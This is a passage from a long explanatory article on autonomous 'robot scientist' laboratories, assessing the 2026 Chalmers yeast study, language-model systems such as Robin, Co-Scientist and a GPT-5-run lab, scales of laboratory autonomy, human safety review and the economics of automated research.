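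Some of the results can fairly be called new. Brunnsåker and colleagues report that several of the interactions were previously unknown, including the one between arginine and caffeine, but they acknowledge that other researchers had already connected glutamate with tolerance of formic acid. They call their hypotheses "simple" and the interactions "underexplored", which is more modest than the headline.

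The word "validates" is harder to justify, because validation in science usually means that a finding has survived attempts to show it is wrong, and each of these findings has survived only one experiment. The findings also cover only one strain of yeast in one basic medium, and the team did not test any of the proposed mechanisms. The 2026 study has no equivalent of the purified-protein tests that people ran on two of Adam's 12 confirmations.

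The team tested only seven of the system's 1,933 original hypotheses, or about 0.4%. The interaction between lysine and sucrose is a discovery in the ordinary sense that nobody expected it. But the system's prediction was wrong, so the discovery came more from the experiment than from the hypothesis.

A fair summary for the press would have been that the system found a few promising interactions in yeast and predicted one of them well. This is still a respectable result for a first trial. Biologists often publish findings with about this much evidence, and other laboratories then find out which ones hold up.

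### Why the team recorded its failures

Brunnsåker and colleagues argue for recording every result, including those that contradict the hypothesis, partly to avoid paying for the same experiment twice. They also point out that a failed prediction can lead to a real finding, as it did with lysine, or show which assumption was wrong. For example, glutamate did not build up, which suggests that the system should also account for reaction rates.

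The study's own results are another argument for publishing failures. If the team had published only the successes with caffeine, spermine and aminoadipate, the system would have appeared to predict the direction of an effect correctly every time, when it was actually right about half the time. The unexpected effects in the controls are also known only because the team reported them. Scientists often leave such results unpublished, which makes methods look more reliable than they are and leads other laboratories to repeat the same failures.

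Stored failures can also be misleading. In the experiment that counted against the hypothesis about proline and formic acid, the cells showed no clear build-up of proline, so the result is little evidence of what more proline inside the cells would do. For this reason, Gower writes that the stored data only "partially" assessed the hypothesis. In the lactic acid experiment, added proline did build up. It would be fairer to repeat the formic acid test under conditions in which the cells accumulate proline, but researchers would have no reason to do so if the database recorded only "refuted".

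## What the language models contribute

In the 2026 study, rules and statistics produced all nine hypotheses, and the language models only turned them into experimental plans. The mixed results are therefore little evidence for or against language models. The rest of the system, including its robots, measurements and statistics, would be the same without them.

### What ordinary software could replace

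Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge that rule-based programs could have done some of this work. They used language models partly to develop the system faster, because rule-based programs take time and expertise to write and test. The language models also helped connect the abstract output of the logic programs to the practical details of an experiment. They suggested biological mechanisms behind the hypotheses, but the team made little use of these suggestions.

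Faster development is useful, but it doesn't improve the results. Connecting abstract rules to practical experiments is also not entirely new, because Adam's software used hand-written rules to choose nutrients and lay out plates.

The 2026 experiments would suit a template even better, because they nearly all have the same eight groups of yeast. The hypothesis already specifies the amino acid and the harmful chemical, and the regression supplies the possible negative controls. Doses are harder to fill in, because only some rules include one, such as 0.1 molar lithium chloride. For the others, the plan has to supply a concentration that slows yeast growth without stopping it. A language model may have learned suitable values from published papers. A robot could also find them by growing yeast at several concentrations first, which might have prevented the toxicity problem in the aminoadipate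 experiment.

Leaving the mechanisms unused may be the biggest missed opportunity. A language model trained on the biological literature might have suggested that BCY1 was a regulator, a possibility Adam's software could not consider. The robot could then have looked for an experiment to distinguish that explanation from its own.

The main text of the journal article does not compare the system with a version without language models, or with a language model working without the logical rules. The abstract says that combining language models with logical rules improves coherence and reliability. This is plausible, but the experiments do not show how large the improvement is.

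*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, reaches a similar conclusion about automated laboratories in general. Language models add flexible interfaces, access to knowledge and the ability to assemble plans, but laboratories still need all the engineering they needed before.

### Mistakes about direction and combined conditions

The language models had trouble with hypotheses that combined several conditions. Brunnsåker and colleagues report that in testing, the models confused the direction of effects and misinterpreted how the conditions overlapped. The article does not give the number of errors.

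Direction is easy to get wrong when a hypothesis has to be reversed before testing. The original hypothesis about caffeine was that less arginine increases resistance. The reverse is that more arginine decreases resistance. Both halves have to change, and a model that changes only one will predict the opposite effect. Ordinary software can check this by counting an increase as +1 and a decrease as −1, then multiplying:

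less arginine (−1) × more resistance (+1) = −1

more arginine (+1) × less resistance (−1) = −1

The products match, so the reversal is correct.

Combined conditions are harder. An invented example is the hypothesis that arginine protects yeast exposed to lithium and concentrated sugar together. Testing it requires yeast with both stresses, each stress alone and neither, which doubles the number of groups from eight to 16. A plan that tests lithium on one plate and sugar on another would not test the hypothesis, though it might look sensible.

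The team suggests trying newer language models, or making the agents work directly with the database so that it constrains their reasoning. The article also says language models in general are unreliable with formal languages and logic. That was fair for the 2024 version of GPT-4o used in the study, but it is no longer true of the best models.

Newer systems do well at similar planning tasks. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes an agent that writes laboratory protocols from plain-language requests. Software checks each protocol for errors, which the agent then corrects. The agent produced a successful protocol on the first attempt 97% of the time, though the tests were in simulated laboratories.

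*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, provides evidence from a physical laboratory. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, designed 480 plates of experiments, each with up to 78 different mixtures. Only two plates had fundamental flaws. In one, GPT-5 changed the fixed volume of a buffer to make room for other ingredients, which overfilled the wells. In the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in the wells.

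GPT-5's error rate was below 1%, but this counts only designs that had already passed an automatic check. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail. The check covered details such as volumes, controls and available ingredients, but did not assess whether an experiment was worth doing.

These results suggest that a newer model with good checks would make few mechanical mistakes in the Chalmers system. They are weaker evidence about how it would handle hypotheses that combine conditions, because neither study tested such reasoning directly. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) introduces a benchmark based on expert protocols and real experiments, and finds that existing agents still fall short of what fully autonomous laboratory work requires.

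### Drug pairs from GPT-4

King and colleagues had already tried using a language model to form hypotheses. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 for pairs of drugs that might work together against breast cancer. The pairs had to harm MCF7, a common line of breast cancer cells, but not MCF10A, a line of non-cancerous breast cells. The drugs also had to be affordable, and preferably approved in the United States, and at least one in each pair had to be a non-cancer drug.

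GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs of non-cancer drugs. The researchers found none of the pairs in the cancer literature, although other scientists had tested several of the drugs individually. GPT-4 also proposed two pairs of cancer drugs as positive controls and two pairs it predicted would be harmless as negative controls. The researchers then tested all the pairs with automated laboratory equipment.

The main measure was the highest single agent (HSA) score. In outline, it is:

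HSA score = effect of both drugs − effect of the stronger drug alone

Five of the 12 pairs had positive scores in the cancer cells, and three of these beat the better positive control. The team retested three of the five in a second round.

| Drug pair | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Itraconazole and atenolol | 4.83 | Not retested |
| Simvastatin and disulfiram | 3.29 | 4.75 |
| Dipyridamole and mebendazole | 2.49 | 1.10 |
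| Doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide (positive control) | 1.02 | Not retested |
| Furosemide and mebendazole | 0.72 | Not retested |
| Disulfiram and hydroxychloroquine | 0.60 | 1.08 |

All three retested pairs had positive scores again, which is encouraging, but the highest-scoring pair was not retested. Scoring higher than the positive controls is also a modest achievement, because one of them, a pair of drugs used to treat breast cancer, scored −2.59.

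The HSA score is a lenient test. Suppose one drug kills 40% of the cells, another kills 30%, and the two together kill 50%. The score is 10, so the pair looks successful. But if the drugs acted independently, 60% of the cells would survive the first drug and 70% of those would survive the second, leaving 42% alive and 58% dead. By the standard of the yeast experiments, this pair would have a negative interaction.

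The team next gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for new pairs. Three of the four it proposed had positive scores, compared with five of the 12 in the first round. With so few pairs, an improvement at least this large would happen by chance about 28% of the time, according to a new calculation. The team also did not test randomly chosen drug pairs, so the success rate without GPT-4 is unknown.

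GPT-4's explanations were often poor. It proposed that itraconazole, an antifungal drug, would damage the membranes of cancer cells. Itraconazole does this to fungi by blocking production of ergosterol, which human cells do not make. When the researchers asked whether mammalian cells make ergosterol, GPT-4 correctly answered no. Another explanation relied on cimetidine reducing stomach acid, which is irrelevant to cells in a dish.

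Yet itraconazole with atenolol had the highest score in the first round. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, explains that this can happen because an experiment shows whether the predicted result occurred but does not test the language model's account of the cause. A wrong explanation still matters because researchers may use it to choose the next drug.

King told the University of Cambridge that an AI scientist "can now be a collaborator in the scientific process". The study supports this in a limited sense, since GPT-4 suggested some pairs worth testing further. The results come from cells in dishes, so they do not show that any pair would help a patient.

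### Robin and Co-Scientist

Later systems use several language-model agents and search the literature before they propose anything. FutureHouse, a research organisation, built Robin to find new treatments for disease. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes its work on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

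Robin began with a literature review and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away waste, a process called phagocytosis. It then evaluated possible drugs, and people tested ten of them. Robin's data-analysis agent examined the results and found that a compound called Y-27632 increased phagocytosis. Robin next suggested measuring gene activity in the treated cells. People ran that experiment too, and the agent found higher activity in ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells.

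Robin used the results from the first set of drugs to propose a second. The best of these was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. It increased phagocytosis 1.89-fold compared with untreated controls, according to Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026). *Nature* published the work in May 2026, including follow-up tests in cells taken more directly from human eyes. The experiments confirmed an effect on cells but did not test whether ripasudil improves or protects sight.

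*Nature* published Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) on the same day. In this system, some agents generate hypotheses, others criticise them, and a ranking agent compares them in pairs in a tournament. Another agent combines and improves the winners. The process resembles a debate between researchers, whereas the Chalmers system ranks hypotheses by weights learned from measurements.

Human scientists tested Co-Scientist's ideas on three problems:

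- **Leukaemia:** Co-Scientist proposed KIRA6, a compound that researchers had not previously tested against acute myeloid leukaemia. In laboratory tests, it killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy cells.
- **Liver scarring:** It proposed new drug targets, and experiments on organoids, which are small clusters of cells that imitate an organ, supported them.
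- **Antibiotic resistance:** It proposed a way for bacteria to transfer genes that matched a finding scientists at Imperial College London had made but not yet published, as Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* describes.

The third result is a different kind of evidence from the other two because the experiments had already been done. The test was whether Co-Scientist could reach the same answer without seeing their results.

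Olivier Elemento, a biomedical researcher who wrote a commentary for *Nature*, pointed out that the successful hypotheses in both papers mostly recombined known facts, as Clinical Laboratory International reports. Robin's developers similarly conceded in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that ripasudil was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to a famously original move by Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo. This limit on the claims is reasonable, but it would also apply to Adam's hypotheses. Recombining facts can still produce a useful discovery if nobody has tested the combination.

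People carried out the experiments in these studies, so neither system was a robot scientist. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (2026), by Samuel Schmidgall and a large Google team, describes a later setup that comes a little closer, connecting Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor for making thin, layered materials. Co-Scientist designed a safer way to make one, and the reactor produced a material with important structural similarities to the target.

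### GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

The GPT-5 experiment comes closest to a language model running a laboratory over many rounds. Smith and colleagues, from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, used GPT-5 to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply. Their method, cell-free protein synthesis, makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells.

In each of six rounds, GPT-5 designed mixtures of ingredients, and Ginkgo's robots prepared them and measured how much protein each mixture made. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next round. Staff had written the robots' detailed instructions, and they prepared and loaded the materials. The work took six months and covered more than 28,000 different mixtures.

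The cheapest mixture made protein at $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe, and produced 27% more protein per litre. The team repeated the best mixtures by hand in small tubes but took the published recipe's figures from its paper, so differences between the two laboratories could explain some of the improvement.

GPT-5 also was not responsible for all of the saving. After the third round, staff improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. They then gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools, more detailed measurements and the paper with the previous best recipe. Results improved sharply in the next round, but so much had changed that nobody can tell which change mattered most.

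A new calculation from the published prices and yields raises a further doubt. About half the saving came from the higher yield, and most of the rest came from using less bacterial extract and DNA, which together made up over 90% of the old recipe's cost. GPT-5 did not choose those smaller amounts, because the standard procedure used them in every mixture. It found other ingredients that gave a high yield with them.

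GPT-5's most interesting contribution may have been to suggest new ingredients. It proposed more than 20 that were not on the original list, and several appeared in the best mixtures. It suggested some of these before the team showed it the earlier paper, which had independently found them useful.

The experiment also casts doubt on using one language model to judge another's plans, as the Chalmers system does. In the first three rounds, a second language model graded GPT-5's designs. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with low grades, and costs also fell in rounds without grading. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the grades were useful. Such judging may still work, but the Chalmers team would need to test whether its second agent picks better plans than a random choice would.

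GPT-5 was improving a recipe, so this was more a self-driving laboratory than a robot scientist. GPT-5 did propose explanations for the results, such as that the compound spermidine helps by stabilising DNA and RNA. The team found them plausible but said they needed further experiments.

### The case for logical scaffolds

With a logical scaffold, researchers can trace each hypothesis back to the rule and the measurements behind it. If the measurements turn out to be wrong, software can find every hypothesis that depends on them. It is harder to trace why GPT-4 suggested a drug pair, and any explanation it generates may be doubtful too.

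A database also keeps a reliable record of past results. When Abdel-Rehim and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a third set of drug pairs, it repeated quinacrine with celecoxib, a pair from the first round that had scored −2.21. A simple search of the stored results would have prevented this.

In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) argue for a record that links every result to the hypothesis behind it. They describe the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal" in current AI systems. The Chalmers database is a practical example of such a record.

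Rules learned from measurements may also reveal links that nobody has written about, since the regression can connect two traits simply because they occur together in thousands of strains. Agents' choices, by contrast, draw on knowledge that people have already documented, as *AI for Biologists* notes.

Several of the Chalmers system's hypotheses were wrong even though they were easy to trace. The scaffold helps people find mistakes more than it prevents them.

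### The case for freer models

The main argument for giving language models more freedom is that they can consider many more kinds of ideas. The Chalmers system could propose only that the amount of an amino acid or a similar compound changes a trait. Robin chose a biological process to target, found drugs that might affect it and suggested a different kind of experiment to explain the result, all without anyone having to write a separate rule for each step.

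Freer systems also need less hand-built structure. The Chalmers team had to build its database and formal vocabulary first, and would have to add to them for each new kind of hypothesis. Rodriques and colleagues say a small team took two and a half months from the idea for Robin to submitting a paper, though the team already had Robin's component agents.

Language models may explore less widely than their training would allow. Four of GPT-4's first 12 drug pairs included disulfiram, a treatment for alcoholism. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues compared GPT-4 with two other language models and found that certain drugs came up repeatedly, though the pairings varied more.

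The better design may depend on the problem. Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* that built-in constraints work well when researchers know the important variables, because the software then needs less data. They consider flexible models more suitable when many important variables are unknown or hard to write down. By this reasoning, logic suits a question about which amino acid changes resistance to lithium, while a language model suits a broad search for ways to treat an eye disease.

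The two designs can also work together. A language model could propose hypotheses, while ordinary software checks their direction, looks for earlier results and records where each idea came from. The GPT-5 laboratory already did part of this by letting the model choose from a wide range of mixtures but requiring it to describe them in a strict format.

### An experiment to compare the designs

The published success rates cannot settle which approach is better, because the studies asked different questions and used different definitions of success. A fair comparison would use the same yeast, robots and statistical tests for four methods:

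| Source of the hypotheses | Source of the plans |
|---|---|
| Rules and regression | Fixed template |
| Rules and regression | Language model |
| Language model | Language model |
| Random pairs of amino acids and harmful chemicals | Fixed template |

Comparing the first two methods would show what the language model adds as a planner, and comparing the second and third would show whether it proposes better hypotheses than the rules. The random pairs would show how often a prediction succeeds by chance, which neither the yeast study nor the breast cancer study measured.

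Each method would have to state the direction of the effect in advance. Researchers should remove interactions already in the literature, since a language model might simply remember them. They should also use more controls and repeats than the 2026 study did.

The comparison would have to be much larger than the 2026 study. If one method were right 50% of the time and another 70%, by a standard calculation researchers would need about 93 hypotheses per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With one plate per hypothesis, four methods would need about 370 plates, without repeats. The Chalmers team used eight plates, but an experiment of this size is possible, since the GPT-5 laboratory ran 480 in six months.

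However, limiting every method to amino acids and harmful chemicals would hide the main advantage of a freer model. A second trial could let each method propose anything the laboratory can test. Biologists could then judge how new and important each confirmed result was, without knowing which method produced it.

Researchers could test the planning step much more cheaply, without growing yeast. They could give the same hypotheses, including ones with combined conditions, to a template, GPT-4o and a current language model. Experts would then check the plans for the wrong direction, missing groups and unsuitable doses, without knowing which program wrote each one. The Chalmers team has published its code and prompt templates, so other researchers could start with those.

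## How much of the work people still do

People still have to prepare the chemicals, whichever program plans the experiment, and in the 2026 system a person also had to approve every plan before the robots ran it. "Autonomous" could mean that nobody chose the hypothesis, that nobody touched the plates, or that nobody checked the conclusion. A laboratory can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others, so it is more useful to ask who did each task.

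### The division of labour

This table covers Adam's study of yeast genes, Eve's drug screening and the 2026 yeast experiments.

| Task | Adam | Eve | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | People | People | People |
| Building the knowledge base | People, using public databases | People engineered the yeast tests and defined the QSAR problem | People, using public databases |
| Forming hypotheses | Software | Software predicted which compounds would work | Software |
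| Choosing experiments | Software | Software, after a random first batch | Mostly software |
| Planning experiments | Software, following fixed rules | Software, within a test that people designed | Language models, within limits that people set |
| Handling materials | Robots; people restocked, removed waste and dealt with faults | Robots; people prepared yeast and started some programs | Robots; people prepared stocks and reference samples, and moved some plates and files |
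| Judging safety | People, by fixing the kinds of experiment in advance | People, by fixing the kinds of experiment in advance | A person checked each plan |
| Interpreting results | Software did the statistics; people checked the biology | Software ranked compounds; people tested the enzymes | Software did the statistics; people explained the biology |
| Deciding what matters | People | People | People |

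Adam came closest to running unattended. Its builders reported that it could work for a few days without anyone stepping in, though they advised having a technician nearby. The OECD writes that Adam needed technicians only to add supplies and remove waste, but that describes Adam when everything was working. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (Fox and Martens, 2026) notes that clogs, precipitates and contamination can still stop an automated laboratory, although experienced technicians deal with them routinely.

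Eve needed more preparation. People defined the task, engineered the yeast tests and set up the QSAR problem. Williams and colleagues write that this was "the extent of human intellectual effort". People also mixed the yeast strains outside the machine, looked after the stocks, and started certain programs by hand between stages. These programs always ran in the same order, so starting them required no judgement. The claim about intellectual effort is fair for the screening cycles, but it leaves out the later tests on purified enzymes, which people carried out.

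In the 2026 study, people prepared the stock solutions, occasionally moved plates, and carried instructions and data between machines that were not networked. They also made the standard yeast extract for the mass spectrometer by hand, pouring boiling ethanol over the cells and returning the mixture to a hot water bath.

Brunnsåker and colleagues write that the only intellectual input people needed to provide was defining the system's "scope and limitations". This involved a lot of work, because the team split each hypothesis into its two testable parts and decided how to test them. They suggest that language models might do this in future, but did not try it. The system's analysis ended with statistics and a short summary, so people probably also supplied most of the biological explanations, such as the one involving TORC1.

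### More kinds of experiment, more handovers

The 2026 system can plan and measure more than Adam could. Adam varied the strains and nutrients, and measured only growth. The 2026 experiments covered 52 conditions, made from 21 nutrient mixtures and eight treatments, and the system measured small molecules inside the cells as well as growth. Its choice of experiments was still restricted, and King observes that every existing AI scientist draws its experiments from a small set of actions that people have defined.

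This extra range probably caused some of the manual work. Adam's robot arms moved plates between instruments in a single enclosure, whereas the 2026 study used separate machines to prepare the plates, grow the yeast and analyse its chemistry. Someone has to carry plates or transfer files between any of these machines that are not connected.

The newer system is therefore not clearly more automated than Adam. An exact comparison would need figures such as the hours of human labour per hypothesis or the longest time each system ran without help. Adam's builders reported that it could run without help for up to a few days. Brunnsåker and colleagues give neither figure, but each of their plates grew for only 20 hours, and a person had to approve the plan first.

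The paper states that the workflow "is not fully automated" and that better scheduling software could help to make it "truly autonomous". Wik's headline for the Chalmers announcement nevertheless says that the AI scientist "autonomously generates and validates" discoveries. "Autonomously" is reasonable for generating the hypotheses, which the software did by itself once people had built it, but misleading for validating them, because the experiments depended on human approval and manual work. The announcement mentions "minimal human intervention", but not the plate transfers, the file transfers or the safety review.

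### Placing the three systems on a scale

Several researchers have proposed scales of laboratory autonomy, often based on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* compares the researcher to the driver and the laboratory equipment to the vehicle. A laboratory can be autonomous and still depend on outside suppliers for its chemicals, much as a self-driving car still needs someone to charge it.

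King's 2026 survey uses six levels:

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculations and searches on request | All the scientific work |
| 1 | One defined task, such as analysing data | Define the task and interpret the result |
| 2 | Several linked tasks, perhaps including hypotheses | Repeatedly select, approve or transfer information |
| 3 | Chooses and runs experiments and updates a model, within a fixed question | Set the goal, the allowed actions and the limits |
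| 4 | Runs a research programme and forms its own smaller questions | Set broad goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5 | Finds important problems and invents new concepts and methods | Nothing within the process of discovery |

The following placements are a new assessment based on the published descriptions of each machine.

Adam fits Level 3. People fixed the question and the kinds of experiment, and within those limits Adam could choose experiments, run them and use the results in the next cycle. The evidence that it could repeat this cycle comes from its rerun of the 2004 prototype's problem, to which people already knew the answers.

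Eve only just reaches Level 3, in the rounds where its software learned from earlier results and chose the next compounds. People still had to start some of the programs. The screening that found TNP-470 would rank lower, because Eve tested the whole collection rather than choosing which compounds to test.

The 2026 system fits Level 2 better than Level 3. A person had to approve each plan, people carried information between machines, and the results did not change the rules or weights behind the original hypotheses. The system did once turn a result into a new hypothesis about aminoadipate, so it partly meets the requirements for Level 3. King describes Level 2 as having "substantial" human involvement, and his group could reasonably argue that a quick safety check is not substantial.

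Other scales would give different answers, mostly because they treat human approval differently. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of language-model systems in chemistry, ranks a system by the largest loop it can reliably complete without a "mandatory human gate", a step where work stops until a person acts. The 2026 safety review is such a gate. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) has a level at which software writes the procedures and a person authorises key steps, which describes the Chalmers arrangement almost exactly. Fox and Martens are more lenient. The fourth level of their scale, which runs from 0 to 5, allows people to oversee both goals and safety as long as the system chooses each new experiment.

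*Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* places both Adam and Eve at the fourth of its five levels, which it compares to a skilled laboratory assistant. It also describes a scale that rates hardware and software separately, and argues that software matters more because laboratory robots rarely do anything a person could not do by hand. This is a good reason to care more about the quality of the 2026 system's hypotheses than about who moved its plates. The manual steps still matter for scale, though, because carrying thousands of plates would need a large staff.

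Fox and Martens note that a reliable Level 2 facility may be more useful to a university than a fragile Level 4 prototype.

### Why the safety review is harder to remove

Moving a plate between machines is the same job every time, and it is easy to check that the plate has arrived. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest using custom robots or placing the machines closer together in the laboratory. Both options cost money but require no scientific advance.

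A safety review has to assess plans that nobody has seen before. King warns that software can combine individually safe steps into a dangerous sequence. The most serious mistakes may also be rare, so a long run of safe experiments is limited evidence that an automatic reviewer would catch a dangerous one.

The laboratory's rules required the human check even though a language model had already considered safety when it chose the plan. Brunnsåker and colleagues propose adding agents that would look up chemicals in safety databases and check each plan against the laboratory's regulations. They acknowledge that researchers are still developing such methods.

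A simpler approach may work for a system this narrow. Steps that never change, such as the extraction with very hot ethanol, need only one assessment. People could also review the stock chemicals once, set a maximum dose for each, and decide which ones the robots must never mix. A laboratory with 30 chemicals, for example, would have only 435 pairs to check. Software could then approve any plan within these limits and send the others to a person.

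This would work less well as the planner gained more freedom. A fixed list would soon be out of date if the planner could order new chemicals, combine several at once or invent a procedure. Language models are attractive as planners because they are flexible, but that flexibility makes the review harder to automate.

King's survey recommends that a person should explicitly authorise any hazardous or irreversible action, and that emergency stops and other physical safeguards should work independently of the AI. Fox and Martens similarly recommend human checkpoints before high-risk steps, and suggest extending the role of the biosafety committees that many institutions already have. Under these recommendations, a future robot scientist could still run routine yeast experiments without approval.

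### Slow and noisy experiments

Even in a fully automated laboratory, yeast would take time to grow. Suppose a cycle takes 30 hours, 20 of them for growth. If software and robots could do everything else instantly, the cycle would be only 1.5 times as fast.

Robots can grow many plates at once to test more hypotheses, but this does not help when each experiment depends on the result of the last. King's group thought that a radically better model of the diauxic shift would need hundreds or thousands of cycles. At 45 hours for each set of growth curves, 1,000 consecutive cycles would take just over five years, even with no time between them.

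Noise makes the problem worse. Detecting an effect half as large usually takes about four times as many repeats, which take up plate space that could be used to test other hypotheses. An unclear result can also leave an automated loop unable to select its next step. King argues that an AI scientist should be able to tell whether a failed prediction counts against the hypothesis or comes from a problem with the procedure, chemicals, instrument or analysis. When glutamate did not build up in the 2026 study, people had to work out what this meant for the hypotheses.

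In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) estimate from a literature review that existing AI could make research about twice as fast. Future systems might make mental tasks up to 100 times faster and physical tasks up to 25 times faster, but biological processes that can't be sped up could prevent much of this gain. The eight senior researchers they consulted doubted that AI would greatly speed up designing and running experiments, but found large gains more plausible in writing and publishing papers.

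Some of the delay, though, comes from logistics rather than biology. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated protein-engineering project that took six months, including shipping delays. Its developers thought that continuous operation could reduce this to one or two weeks. The choice of measurement also affects speed. Williams and colleagues acknowledged that waiting for yeast to grow limited Eve's speed, but wrote that they could make the tests much faster. Biology limits the speed of every autonomous loop, but current machines have not necessarily reached that limit.

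### Working with scientists, and the goal for 2050

King and Tiukova told Wik that, for now, autonomous AI will help scientists rather than replace them, by taking on more of the routine cycles of forming and testing hypotheses. King said people remain essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and providing ethical oversight. These tasks are close to the first and last rows of the division of labour, which have not changed since Adam.

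In his survey, King argues that people should continue to set the priorities. Software can estimate how much an answer would reduce scientific uncertainty, but it cannot decide by itself which human needs should come first. His argument is mainly about who ought to decide, so it would still apply if the software became much better at science.

The long-term aim of the Nobel Turing Challenge is to develop, by 2050, AI systems that can automate discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. King writes that progress is "ahead of schedule". Alexander Tobias, who co-wrote the review that placed Adam and Eve at the fourth of five levels, said in 2025 that no laboratory had reached the fifth. He has since told Pharmaceutical Technology that some developers may be approaching it.

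King also insists on reporting autonomy separately from scientific importance. A Level 3 system could make an important discovery, and a Level 5 system could produce trivial or incorrect work. A machine that still needed technicians to carry its plates might make a Nobel-quality discovery, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it had met the challenge's automation requirement.

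## What robot scientists cost and who pays for them

King told Robohub that his group wants to change the economics of science, which is why Adam is partly named after Adam Smith. He compares a typical laboratory, with one lead researcher, some postdocs and a few students, to a cottage industry, and thinks science needs factories. Factories are expensive to build, though, and the main papers on Adam, Eve and the 2026 system give little information about what the machines cost or whether they make discoveries cheaper.

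### What the machines cost

In 2010, a year after Adam's results came out, Sparkes and colleagues wrote that they did not yet consider their robot scientists "cost-effective" compared with people. A laboratory had to buy the equipment, train staff to use it, and keep paying for servicing and repairs. The paper gives no price for either machine, but it describes Eve as equal to the best systems in the pharmaceutical industry, so Eve was probably expensive.

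The team expected costs to fall as laboratory automation became more common and reliable. It also pointed out that human scientists doing the same number of experiments would need salaries and their own instruments, and would not work all night. This argument is fair for a study as large as Adam's, with more than six million measurements, but weaker for a small study that one person could do with a pipette and a shared instrument.

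According to Fox and Martens, a single high-end instrument often costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and some large automated facilities have cost tens of millions. The owner also pays for software, data storage, space and specialised staff. The yearly service contract alone often costs a substantial fraction of an instrument's purchase price.

Most of these costs stay the same whether the robots are busy or idle, so the cost of an experiment depends heavily on how many the laboratory runs:

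cost per plate = (yearly fixed cost ÷ plates per year) + materials per plate

Suppose a machine costs £500,000 a year to own and staff, and each plate needs £500 of materials. These prices are made up, but the plate counts come from the 2026 yeast study and OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.

| Plates in a year | Total cost | Cost per plate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | £504,000 | £63,000 |
| 480 | £740,000 | About £1,540 |

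If one plate in four produced a sound finding, each finding would cost £252,000 in the first case and about £6,200 in the second. Doubling the success rate would halve both figures, so better hypotheses can save as much money as cheaper robots. (Eve also does other work, so eight plates would not have to cover all its costs.)

Brunnsåker and colleagues write that experiments remain "costly" even with automation, which is one reason they reuse old data. They do not give the cost per experiment, per tested hypothesis or per finding in the main text. They call the chemical analysis "low-cost", which could well be true of each extra sample, but a mass spectrometer is expensive to buy.

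King told Robohub in April 2026 that the cost of science is falling. He argued that AI can now do much of the thinking and robots can do the experiments, so laboratories no longer need to employ people to move things around. He gave no figures. Each step may well be getting cheaper, but a laboratory could still pay more per discovery if most of its experiments led nowhere.

The economic model that Williams and colleagues built for Eve compares two ways of using the same robot, so it does not show whether a robot is cheaper than human scientists. One aim of the Genesis project is to make that comparison directly and show that robot scientists can investigate an area of science faster and more cheaply than people can. The Genesis machine was still unfinished at the last published update.

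### Making equipment last

A machine's cost per year also depends on how long it stays in use. The Aberystwyth team commissioned Eve in 2009, and the Chalmers team was still using it for the yeast experiments about 16 years later. Most of what was new in the 2026 system was software, which is a cheaper way to get new research than building another robot.

Plans to demolish King's laboratory at Chalmers put Eve's future in doubt, according to *He wants to teach robots to do Nobel Prize-level research* (Ohlsson, 2024), an article in the Swedish magazine Universitetsläraren. King learned in October 2023 that the university planned to renovate the building and use the space for undergraduate teaching, with work due to start in 2025. He said Eve could run for another five to ten years but was too old and fragile to move.

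Fredrik Nilsson, a deputy vice-chancellor, told Ohlsson that the building needed a complete renovation and that the university needed space for more students. Chalmers planned a new laboratory for Genesis. In the university's 2026 announcement, Wik describes Eve as updated with language models and does not mention the renovation.

Fox and Martens advise laboratories to budget from the start for replacing equipment, choose designs they can upgrade part by part, and decide in advance when to retire a machine. Eve's case shows a less obvious risk, that the room housing a working robot can become unavailable.

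Laboratories can also save money by using equipment they already own. An article in Science in Parliament (2025) argues for mobile robots of roughly human size. Almost all scientific equipment is designed for people, so these robots could work in existing laboratories and share instruments with the staff. The article also notes that industrial robots are rapidly getting cheaper.

A mobile robot might suit the Chalmers system, in which people still carried some plates between machines, because it could take over that job without anyone rebuilding the laboratory. It would probably be slower than fixed arms in an enclosure like Adam's, but speed matters little when the yeast takes 20 hours to grow.

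### The years without money

King blames the field's slow progress after Adam partly on the financial crisis. He told Robohub that review panels at the British research councils, which distribute public money for science, used to choose the most exciting proposals. After the crisis they became more cautious and focused more on what would help Britain financially in the near term. His group "couldn't get funding for many years", and few other researchers were interested in automating science. Interest grew as AI became more prominent, especially after 2017.

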